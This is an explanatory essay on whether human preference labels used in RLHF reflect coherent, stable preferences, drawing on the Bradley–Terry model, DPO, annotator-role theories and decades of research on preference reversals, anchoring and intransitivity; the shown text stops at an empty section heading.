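# When human preferences are coherent, and when human feedback is a reliable training signal

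## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Engineers first train a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. Predicting the next word is a different skill from answering a question well, and nobody has a formula that a computer could use to check whether an answer is good. So developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the first to write answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries and, by 2022, to general-purpose assistants.

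This process works only if the verdicts carry information about what raters prefer. A rater who clicks on answer A may have a settled view that A is better, may have formed that view in the ten seconds before clicking, or may have no view and click only because the form requires a choice. The database records the same entry in each case, so training treats all three the same way.

### From the screen to the trained system

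Here, an evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an output is used in training, and an annotator is an evaluator whom a company hires for the task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant, with about 40 annotators, who were contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

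In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example of a single comparison, using the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Answer A mentions Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A, and the record of that choice is the preference label.

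The label records less than the annotator may have had in mind. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early interface had eight points and no tie. The developers then reduced the grade to a binary label, A over B or B over A. This label marks the winning answer only as better than the other, and both may be wrong.

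Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine outputs at once to get more labels from each sitting. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so one annotator's ranking produced 36 labels. They collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts, and most comparisons had only one annotator because of cost.

The next step is the reward model. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number for any prompt and answer. To tie those numbers to the labels, developers need some assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

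P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lambert derives the formula by giving each answer a positive strength and assuming that A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, so that r can be any number, this fraction equals σ(r_A − r_B).

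If the Rayleigh answer scores 2.3 and the vague one scores 1.2, the difference is 1.1. The model then predicts that evaluators will prefer the Rayleigh answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)), or about three times in four. Adding a hundred to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

In training, developers start with the labels and look for the scores that make them most probable, by minimising the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the whole collection. When two answers' scores differ by 1.1, a label that agrees with the scores adds about 0.29 to the loss, and one that contradicts them adds about 1.39. If three labels in four favour A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The score difference therefore reflects how often evaluators choose one answer over another, and how much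 better that answer is matters only insofar as it changes how often they choose it.

Developers can check whether the fitted scores predict people's choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper, compared the reward model's predicted probabilities with how often people chose one answer over the other. The match was very close on helpfulness data, and the model was slightly under-confident on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The model therefore predicted choices well, but this comparison doesn't establish what those choices express.

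In the last stage, the language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can drift from its starting point, because the reward model is only accurate for outputs resembling those it was trained on. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, also strongly preferred InstructGPT, at about the same rate. The labels therefore contained some signal that was not specific to the people who supplied them.

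Some developers skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that for any reward there is a known best system under the drift penalty: it multiplies the starting system's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

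where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the trained system's probability for that answer and π_ref the starting system's. The awkward term Z(x), which is very expensive to compute, depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each label in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and developers can train on the labels directly. *Direct preference optimisation* thus leaves the reward implicit in the language model, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) holds that the two methods match only under certain conditions. On the meaning of a label the shortcut makes no difference. The clicks are the same clicks, and the same 1952 formula interprets them.

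### What a good label would need

People who call human feedback "reliable" or "inconsistent" often have different faults in mind, and four properties need separating.

A person's preferences are coherent when they are logically consistent with one another. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, traces the idea of a single reward number to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Under this theorem, a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising one numerical utility. Two of the axioms carry over easily to judging outputs. Completeness means that for any two outputs, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The other two axioms govern choices among gambles, which annotators seldom face. Independence of irrelevant wording matters more for feedback. It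 means that a preference should not change between two equivalent descriptions. Someone violates it if she accepts a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate but refuses the same treatment when the leaflet gives 10% mortality.

A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose evaluators choose A over B three times in four, B over C three times in four, and C over A three times in four. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, even though the evaluators clearly favoured one option in each. The model also constrains preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the score differences add up to 2.2, so the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, whether or not people choose that way.

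Completeness is hard to observe because a rating form can make preferences look complete when they aren't. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Many readers will have no opinion, but they will still give one if the form uses an eight-point scale with no option for a tie.

Lambert concludes that essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions hold for RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. That seems right if the axioms are taken strictly. But Bradley–Terry models the probability of each choice, so it allows people to choose differently on different occasions. It requires consistent tendencies, a much weaker condition than consistent choices, and whether people meet even that condition depends on what they are judging.

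A judgement is stable if the evaluator gives it again at another time, in another wording or with the answers in another order. Stability is separate from coherence. An evaluator might rank ten answers without a cycle on Monday and reverse the ranking on Friday, which is coherent on each day but unstable. Another might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A all year, which is stable but incoherent. Rewording a question tests stability, but it can also reveal incoherence, because a person whose judgement changes with the wording holds two preferences that contradict each other.

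In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated measurements agree. In RLHF, the repeated measurement usually comes from a second person. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that annotators from the second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but very different situations could produce them. If every comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it 84% of the time, two annotators will agree on about 73% of comparisons. They will also agree on 73% if everyone sees the same answer on 46% of comparisons and guesses on the rest.

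A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and even a perfectly reliable measurement can be invalid. If a bathroom scale reads four kilograms too high, a man who weighs 70 kilograms will see 74 every morning. A second scale with the same fault would also show 74, and the average of a thousand readings would still be 74.

A constant error does no harm when answers are compared. A scale that adds four kilograms to everyone still ranks people correctly, and if an evaluator gives every answer the same undeserved bonus, the bonus cancels in r_A − r_B. An error does damage when it varies from answer to answer, as a small bonus for length does. Lambert counts verbosity and formatting among the biases that pass from preference data into trained systems. If most annotators share the same taste for length, they agree more often, but their labels become less valid.

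### The assumptions behind the pipeline

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions needed to read labels as preferences: each person has a preference about the response in front of them, the annotation task captures that preference, and combining annotators' answers when they disagree recovers the true signal.

Most of the debate in the field has been about the last of these. Researchers who work on "pluralistic" alignment point out that people disagree because their values differ, and that averaging their judgements may produce a verdict that none of them holds. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers should find out whether people's answers are preferences before asking how to combine them.

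The earlier pair, on which 75% of labels favour A, could come from different kinds of population. Every evaluator might lean towards A but choose B a quarter of the time. Three quarters of them might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Or half might firmly prefer A while the other half have no opinion and click at random. The reward model ends up with a difference of 1.1 in each case, but the right response is to train on the weak preference in the first, consider whose preference should count in the second, and discard half the labels in the third. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that probabilistic models of this kind do not separate a real but wavering preference from the absence of one (survey researchers call an answer with no view behind it a non-attitude) or from answers that follow the wording or the order of presentation.

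The second assumption can fail while the first holds. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may have a settled view. The annotator who reads it as "informative" will pass any test of consistency, but if the developers wanted to know which answer would comfort a distressed user, her labels will be consistently wrong. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, so someone has to ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

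Ghafouri and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold reasonably well where annotators share an understanding of the criterion, already have lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. The sky comparison probably meets these conditions, but judgements of political neutrality or emotional support probably do not. The researchers worry that developers increasingly ask for the latter kind. Since the assumptions can hold to different degrees, it is useful to ask how much signal a given batch of labels carries.

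### What the label is a signal of

Even when a label faithfully records a settled preference, its meaning depends on whose preference it is and what it is about. The InstructGPT annotators did not write most of the prompts and would never use the answers, so they were guessing what a stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' preferences depended on the instructions they received, on being paid for the work, and on who was paying. The researchers told annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could label the same pair of answers in opposite ways without any change in her own preferences.

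Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why an annotator's judgement should lead a developer to change a system. He finds three possible answers. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about something the designers do not decide. Or they may exercise authority, so that their verdict counts because of who they are.

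In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how to get through a three-day water fast. The chatbot gives a day-by-day plan and adds that people with diabetes should see a doctor first. Ten annotators answer the question "Is this output harmful?" Three say yes and seven say no.

If the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, the company should recruit people who judge as the designers do, or who can imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues partly did this when they screened applicants for agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Any departure from what the designers would have said is then an error, and disagreement among annotators is noise. If the designers think the plan is harmful, seven annotators got it wrong, and on Coyne's account the designers have no reason not to overrule them.

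Suppose the annotators supply evidence about what happens to people who follow the plan. The company should then recruit people who are likely to know, which might mean doctors. It might also mean people who have had an eating disorder, since according to Coyne, people in a certain position can often foresee a harm that outsiders miss. An error is a false belief about the effects of fasting, and the designers can hold one as easily as anyone. If annotators disagree, somebody is mistaken, and the case for going with the majority dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, and independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and larger panels are right more often. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is less reliable than any one of them, and is right 35% of the time.

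Annotators' judgements can also be evidence of whether people in a community regard such advice as harmful. For this, the company needs a representative sample, as a pollster does. An annotator reporting her own view can hardly be mistaken about it, so the errors that matter are sampling errors. The three-to-seven split is itself the finding, and recording only the majority answer, "not harmful", would discard the information the company wanted about how opinion is divided.

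Under the authority reading, the ten annotators act like a small legislature. The company picks them at random or as representatives of the public, and agrees beforehand to be bound by the result. They set the standard of harmfulness rather than report on it, though Coyne requires that their verdict still be a recognisable view about harm. Within that limit, there is no fact for the seven to have missed, and grading them against the designers' own answers would defeat the purpose of asking them. Disagreement is expected. Statistics cannot be used to decide whether to settle it by simple majority or by giving more weight to those who would bear the harm, because that is a question of fairness.

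Coyne argues that contractors can have authority over a company they answer to, pointing out that governments create independent agencies and then submit to them. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but his practical examples fall some way short of it. In "jury learning", which he counts as a clear case of authority, the practitioner still decides which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions.

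Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension, citing the researchers' remark that "we are aligning to our preferences". In the original that remark is the second of four caveats. The first is that the system follows the preferences of the annotators, and the others concern the customers whose prompts made up most of the data. The project looks to me-

asure several parties' preferences at once, and "extension" describes only part of it. Bai and colleagues come closer to the evidence reading. They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, though they also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, through which their own opinions could reach the annotators.

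When the instructions don't specify the annotators' role, Coyne expects some annotators to guess at company policy and others to follow their own conscience. He suggests that this may explain some of the low agreement in the field, which is plausible, though he does not test it. InstructGPT's written instructions defined harmlessness as avoiding physical, psychological and social harm, damage to property and the environment, and bad real-world advice, but they did not make clear whose view should settle a doubtful case. Earlier in the project, the researchers had asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class.

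Coyne also recommends splitting the broad question up and choosing a role for each part. Checking whether a stated dose is correct calls for evidence from people who know. The designers can choose a chatbot's tone, and he would give politically contested questions to a representative body. *Safe RLHF* (2023) provides some support for splitting. It reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% when asked only about helpfulness and 66.53% when asked only about safety. The narrower questions produced more reliable judgements, but those judgements would be more valid only if the narrower questions are also the right ones.

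What an evaluator needs also depends on her role. An annotator who extends the designers' judgement needs no opinion of her own about fasting, as long as she can predict theirs, so the first assumption that Ghafouri and colleagues identify hardly matters for her. An annotator who supplies evidence about harm is useful only if her beliefs about fasting are accurate. An annotator who sits in the small legislature must give her own judgement, because a verdict that someone else planted in her would carry that person's authority, if any.

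## When people have settled preferences

An evaluator can give her own judgement only if she has one. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have argued since the 1960s about how often people have one, mostly using evidence from opinion polls, gambling experiments and markets. They agree that people's answers can change when nothing relevant has changed, but disagree about why, and so about when an answer will stay the same.

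### Answers with no opinion behind them

The idea of a non-attitude comes from a survey of American voters, which Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same people the same questions three times over four years. Eight of the questions concerned policy, such as school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. About 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side of a typical issue from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. The correlation between people's positions in 1958 and in 1960 was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the policy questions, against about 0.7 for party loyalty.

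Answers from the third interview are evidence that people hadn't simply changed their minds. If opinions drift, answers from four years ago should predict today's answers less well than answers from two years ago. With steady random drift, a correlation of 0.4 over two years would fall to about 0.16 over four. Converse found no such fall. Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. He explained this by dividing the population into a hard core whose opinions never change and a remainder who answer at random each time. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the other 70% flip coins, this model gives the result of 13 in 20.

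Converse tested the model on the question about government and private business because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to change an informed person's mind. The model fit almost perfectly, and he estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fit the other issues less well, which he attributed to a small group who had moved from one real opinion to another.

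Different people lacked opinions on different issues. Someone might have firm views on race policy and none on foreign aid. Converse found that when respondents had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview, their answers on it were nearly as stable as party loyalty. The same question therefore drew reliable answers from some respondents and worthless ones from others. A single agreement figure for an annotation task may likewise average over annotators who have settled views and annotators who don't.

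Christopher Achen objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could produce the same pattern even if everybody had an opinion, because a person with a steady, moderate view may answer a vague question either way. Once Achen corrected for this measurement error, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. Converse had anticipated the objection and replied that the questions worked well enough for people who cared about the subject. This reply is only partly convincing, because people who care may also hold stronger views, and vague wording is less likely to change the answers of people with strong views.

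John Zaller took a position between these two in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He described the book as "essentially a synthesis and extension" of two of Converse's early papers, according to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015). Zaller thought that most people hold considerations for and against a policy, many of them picked up from the news and never reconciled. When an interviewer asks a question, people average the few considerations that come to mind, which depend on recent events and the questions just before.

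Suppose 70% of a woman's considerations on an issue favour one side, and she answers with the majority of three that occur to her at random. She will take that side 78% of the time, and her answers in two interviews will match 66% of the time. In a population of such people, the rate of matching answers would be almost exactly Converse's 13 in 20, even though nobody chose an answer by flipping a coin.

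If Zaller is right, asking the woman many times would reveal which way she leans, whereas if Converse is right, asking one of his random responders many times would only produce more random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to annotation and use the content being rated to tell the cases apart. An annotator who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting had nothing to form a preference about, but one who wavers over an answer that people can fairly judge in several ways is probably weighing real considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can defensibly train on the second annotator's ratings as a weak preference.

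On Zaller's account, a person's answer will be stable if most of their considerations point the same way. It will also be stable if the same few considerations come to mind every time, but that stability is weaker evidence of a settled preference. An annotation form that always opens with the same instructions and example could make answers repeatable by prompting everyone to think of the same thing.

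### Preferences that the question creates

Psychologists who study decisions went further and argued that people often form a preference while answering. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic retold a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thought the evidence on preferences mostly favoured the third umpire's view. Simon (2008) records another comparison from the same literature, that finding out what people prefer is more like architecture than archaeology because it involves building preferences more than uncovering them.

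Much of the evidence comes from an experiment with bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs such as this:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 on average, and the long shot is worth nearly the same, 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who prefers the safe bet should set a higher price for it than for the long shot.

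Of 173 students, 127 reversed themselves at every opportunity by putting a higher price on the long shot whenever they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness can't explain this, because careless people would make mistakes in both directions. Students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, but chose the long shot and priced the safe bet higher in only 3.1%. They weren't indifferent either, since they reported preferences just as strong when they reversed themselves as when they were consistent. But a confident report is weak evidence of a settled preference, because people will also defend choices they never made (an effect called choice blindness).

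Lichtenstein and Slovic traced the reversals to the way people set prices. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the $16 prize and adjusts down for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. The safe bet's $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment. People choosing between the two bets have no such starting point, and they compare the odds and the losses directly. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this. The relative size of the two prizes affected only the prices people set, and the difference between the possible losses affected only their choices.

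Economists had reason to hope that these reversals were an artefact, because their theories assume that people choose what they value most. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) listed thirteen reasons the result might be irrelevant to economics and designed experiments to test them. They strengthened the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case students behaved differently around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. By then Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the safe bet in one typical pair asked a higher price for the long shot.

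A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing elicit different preferences. Slovic describes a study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) that tested these two explanations. Only 10% of the reversals were cycles. In the rest, the stated price disagreed with what people would choose, and in nearly two thirds of all reversals this was because people priced the long shot too high. People seem to give extra weight to whatever resembles the answer format, so they focus more on a dollar prize when asked for an answer in dollars. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also happen without gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later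 one.

This matters for collecting labels, because some developers ask annotators to compare two answers and others ask for a score. An annotator who scores answers one at a time might focus on whatever is easy to turn into a number, such as a count of factual errors, and pay more attention to tone when she sees two answers side by side. Training on her scores would then produce a different system from training on her comparisons. The experiments with bets give no reason to treat either format as the one that reveals her real view. Slovic points out that "overpricing" only describes a mismatch between price and choice and does not imply that the choice is the true preference.

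There are limits to how much people construct their preferences when asked. Any reasonable person will prefer $5 to $4, however the question is worded. Similarly, if one answer is better on everything an evaluator might care about, it wins no matter how they weigh those things, so the preference should be stable. Preferences are less stable when one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, because the evaluator has to decide on the spot how much each quality counts.

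### Preferences that practice uncovers

In 1996 Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to get rid of the reversals, published a more hopeful interpretation, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need experience to find out what they are and how to act on them. In an unfamiliar task they respond on impulse. With practice, real stakes and feedback, their choices come to reflect what they want, and eventually they also take into account that other people behave sensibly. The students in the gambling experiments had never sold a ticket for a bet before, so by this account their reversals were mistakes due to inexperience.

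Slovic reports that later experiments by Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1996) finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether made reversals less frequent. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) compared market and non-market settings while varying the incentives and feedback. After several rounds of an auction, most people's bids agreed with their choices.

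The best-known field evidence concerns a different anomaly, the endowment effect (people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it). In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave each participant at a sports-card show one of two pieces of memorabilia of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted, because about half would have received the item they liked less. About 45% of professional dealers traded, compared with about 23% of ordinary visitors. Visitors who traded often at such shows behaved much like the dealers.

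People who get less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that experience changed anyone. In a 2011 follow-up, List gave some inexperienced people an incentive to trade over several months, and they too became less reluctant to swap.

Practice has not had the same effect for every kind of object. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that after training and practice rounds, people no longer asked more to sell a mug than others would pay to buy it. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the procedure in 2011 and got the same result for mugs, but people still asked more to sell lottery tickets than others would pay for them. The training was the same in both cases, so people who understand a task may still lack a settled view of an object that is hard to value.

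People who behave consistently after practice may not have discovered what they prefer. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden found signs that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the previous round's price, an effect they called shaping. Bids then converge because everyone is moving towards the same price, whatever each person would have bid without seeing it. Harsh penalties raise a similar doubt, because someone who loses money whenever her answers conflict will learn to make them agree, and she can do so without learning anything about her tastes.

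Feedback on whether annotators agree with others can shape their preferences. If developers grade annotators by comparing their labels with the developers' own, as the InstructGPT researchers did when screening applicants, the annotators may learn only what the developers like.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

A set of answers can seem to come from settled preferences even when its starting point was arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would buy various products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about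 $16.

Each student's values made sense relative to one another, though. More than 95% would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, people said how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who were first asked about 50 cents wanted around 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted around 40. Both groups wanted more money when the noise lasted longer. An economist who saw only one group's answers would have drawn a normal supply curve and mistaken it for a measure of how much people dislike the noise.

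Later studies found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) saw little sign of anchoring when they asked people to value ordinary goods and lotteries, and Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and List (2014) got a much smaller effect when they repeated the noise experiment. So we shouldn't assume that an arbitrary number usually triples what people will pay. But even one clear case would show that a person can fit all her later answers to an arbitrary first one, and that consistent answers therefore don't show she had a preference beforehand.

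How much this matters for feedback depends on what the arbitrary part affects. An annotator who sees a dreadful answer first may give generous scores all day, but a shift in all her scores does no harm when developers compare them only with one another. For the same reason, the students' sensible ordering of the two wines would survive any anchor. The anchor did change how much money a keyboard was worth to them, which is a trade-off between two different kinds of good. An annotator might likewise be dependable about which of two answers is more accurate, but have taken her whole sense of how much warmth to give up for accuracy from the first few examples. Repeating the task with the same examples at the start would not expose this, but giving different annotators different first examples might.

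### Cycles and money pumps

A famous argument for transitivity is that a person whose preferences run in a cycle can lose money without limit. The same argument works against other inconsistencies. For example, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times, but whose final selling prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot.

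An experimenter who owns both bets could sell him the long shot for 550 points, since he says it is worth that much. She could then exchange it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400, the price he set. He now has no bets and 150 fewer points, and she can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained it to students who would not otherwise reconsider. Of the eleven they interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

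Those two had a case, because the money pump requires somebody who knows their answers and keeps offering trades, and they could stop after the first round. Lichtenstein and Slovic report Amos Tversky's argument that nobody can call a rule of thumb irrational without comparing the harm its errors do with the effort of avoiding them. The money pump also doesn't show which answer is wrong, since the student could escape it by lowering one price, raising the other or changing his choice. Nobody trades against annotators' labels, so annotators never lose money because of a cycle in their preferences and have no occasion to notice one.

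True cycles, made up entirely of choices, are harder to find than reversals. Tversky set out to produce them in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five bets whose chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, and showed the odds as the shaded part of a disc. The difference in odds was hard to see between neighbouring bets, so people chose the larger prize. It was obvious between the first and last bets, so there they chose the better odds. As a result, they preferred the first bet to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first. Most of the eight students in the main experiment showed this pattern, though Tversky had selected them from a larger group because they seemed prone to it.

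Tversky took a student to prefer whichever option the student chose more than half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this method can show cycles where there are none. Suppose a person ranks three options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but two thirds of the time he chooses A over B, and he chooses B over C and C over A just as often, which looks like a cycle. The same pattern can appear when developers pool the choices of people who disagree.

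This kind of variation has a limit that researchers can check. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the frequencies of these three choices can't add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If a person made each choice three times in four, the frequencies would add up to 2.25, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and ran new experiments, including one with updated versions of Tversky's bets, and found that nearly everyone's choices stayed within such limits.

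This preserves transitivity but gives up some stability, since a person may have a transitive ranking each time someone asks and still have no single ranking that lasts. A reward model fitted to the choices of the man with three rankings would score all three options equally, as it would for a true cycle.

Checking labels for cycles is also a weaker test of consistency than it appears. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes the check as a cheaper way to measure consistency than asking the same question twice. But Amidei calculates that an annotator answering three comparisons at random, with no ties allowed, will be transitive 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Allowing ties lowers the figure to 48%. He also warns that a broad criterion can produce cycles even when the annotator doesn't waver. An annotator judging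 "overall quality" may prefer sentence A to B for its grammar, and C to A for its fluency.

Checking for cycles is useless when annotators rank several outputs at once, as they did for InstructGPT. A ranking puts the outputs in a single order, so the labels taken from it never form a cycle, even if the annotator's preferences do.

### When neither answer is better

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that lacking a preference can be a reasonable response to the options rather than a defect in the person. In its example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better. The values are then incommensurable, and she has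 what the paper calls a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good.

We can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose a user asks for comments on a first novel. One answer lists the book's faults candidly, the other encourages the writer to keep going, and an evaluator can't say which is better. Someone then corrects a clumsy sentence in the candid answer. If the evaluator had considered the two answers exactly equal, she should now prefer the candid one, so if she still can't say which is better, she has a gap in her preferences rather than a tie.

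The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent incomplete preferences. If forced choices between the two answers split evenly, the reward model gives both the same score, and a small improvement to either one, such as fixing a clumsy sentence, is then enough to make it score higher. The scores don't record that the evaluator had difficulty weighing candour against encouragement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences, and they suggest representations that preserve the incompleteness, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number.

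Defenders of complete preferences can answer with another money pump. The evaluator is willing to exchange the improved candid answer for the encouraging one, and then the encouraging one for the original candid answer, so two swaps leave her with a worse answer than she started with. She can protect herself by refusing anything she ranks below an option she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold more generally that rationality doesn't require all of a person's preferences to fit one utility function, and that people can avoid exploitation without it. This seems right, but the protection works only for someone who remembers her earlier choices, and an annotator who sees each pair of answers in isolation has no record of hers.

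Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss incommensurability as part of a wider criticism of what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment. Its proponents assume that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. They define an aligned system as one that satisfies a person's preferences or, where many people are involved, their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a person forms a preference by first judging the options against particular values, such as honesty or helpfulness, and then weighing those judgements against one another if she can. A label records the preference but not the reasons for it, so it gives a developer little guidance when a new case involves the same values in a different balance. And if a person's preferences change or conflict between settings, it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy.

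Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to meet standards suited to a role, such as that of a good assistant, which the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Developers would then not have to treat every passing preference as a target. Somebody would still have to judge whether a given answer meets the standard, and people can waver over whether an answer is "appropriately candid" just as they do over whether it is "better". The proposal helps most where a standard breaks a broad question into narrower ones that people can answer consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward number can serve for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

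### How annotation compares

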